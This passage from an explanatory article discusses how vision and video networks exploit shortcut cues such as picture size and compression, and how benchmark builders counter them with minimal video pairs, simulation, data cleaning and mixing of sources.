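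The textures show that the networks respond to size even when there is nothing to recognise. The other results are harder to interpret. Shrinking a picture to 112 pixels removes detail as well as traces of its size. The difference pictures contain outlines, which are partly content, and they exaggerate the effect of size because a large picture loses more detail when it shrinks. The difference pictures therefore show how much information about size is available, but not how much of it a network trained on ordinary pictures uses.

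Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to measure the contribution of content directly. They passed the pictures through DINOv2, sorted the outputs into three groups without using the dataset labels, and matched each group to a collection in the way that gave the highest agreement. The groups agreed with the collections for 47% of the pictures, and they conclude that the collections differ little in content.

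That figure is probably too low. Sorting without labels groups pictures by their largest differences, such as people versus landscapes, which may not be the differences between collections. Zeng and colleagues' classifier reached 66% on the same three collections from written descriptions alone.

Content is enough to identify the collection for about two thirds of the pictures, and the networks also respond to size. For many pictures, content and size indicate the same collection, so nobody can yet say how much of the 84.7% accuracy comes from each. A more direct test would be to choose pictures of matching sizes from all three collections, as Grommelt and colleagues did for GenImage.

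Saleknia and Sabokrou compare removing cues one by one to playing Whac-a-Mole, because a network that loses one cue starts using another. The comparison also applies to benchmarks.

### Pairs with opposite answers

Builders can also design the benchmark so that a cue can't help, even if nobody has identified it. They pair every item with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer, and give a model credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that relies on a cue both items share gives the same answer twice, so it gets one of them wrong.

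*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for 55,000 multiple-choice questions about physical events. The videos come from nine sources and include robot recordings and first-person footage. Each question is paired with two similar videos. Random guessing gets the answers for both videos right 25% of the time. People scored 92.9%, and the best openly available model at the time scored 40.2%.

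The scoring method makes a large difference. Suppose a model correctly answers 30% of the pairs from their content and relies on a cue that both videos share for the rest. It would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% if each video counted separately, but only 30% if scored by pairs. A model that relies only on such cues gets 50% on single videos and 0% on pairs, and the pair score is far worse than guessing would give. The real model with 40.2% on pairs must have been right on between 40.2% and 70.1% of single videos, reaching the upper limit if it got exactly one video right in every pair that it failed.

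*TimeBlind* (2026) uses pairs of videos that show the same things and differ only in timing. The best of more than 20 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, told the two videos apart in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people. Newer models may do better.

Pairing blocks only the cues that the two items share. A clip and its reversed copy are about as close as two videos can be, but a network can still distinguish them by noise in black bars. So the builders must also ensure that both items went through the same processing. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, a program matched Krojer and colleagues' videos automatically, and two videos that look alike may still differ in compression. This would matter if the difference were linked to the answer.

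Simulation gives benchmark builders more control. IntPhys 2 tests physical understanding with clips made in virtual environments. Each scene has two clips of possible events and two of impossible ones (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). The same program can render and save all four clips with the same settings. However, simulated scenes differ from real ones.

### What cleaning costs

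Cleaning can remove most of a collection, as it did with Wei and colleagues' Flickr videos and Grommelt and colleagues' pictures. This is often less of a problem for a benchmark than for a training set, because a few thousand test items are enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point.

Removing artificial cues also changes the content of a dataset. Stabilising videos favours calm scenes, and dropping colour channels removes the markings that distinguish many birds. A score on cleaned data may therefore measure performance on an easier or harder task than the intended one. Publishing the original items alongside the cleaned ones lets others measure the difference.

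Mixing sources sometimes takes less work than cleaning them. Liu and He trained networks to match distorted copies of a picture, using each of six collections and a mixture of the same size that took a sixth of its pictures from each. The networks trained on a single collection had their lowest error on that collection, but the mixture gave the lowest average error across all six. For a benchmark, mixing helps only if every source supplies every class in the same proportion, because otherwise the source still predicts the label.

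Cleaning the data and mixing sources do not protect against a cue that every source contains and nobody has thought of. Minderer and colleagues' image-altering network can find some such cues, but it also removes useful content. A new kind of network may also detect traces that earlier ones missed, as pixel-based video models may do with compression. Benchmark builders therefore need to repeat the checks when the models change.
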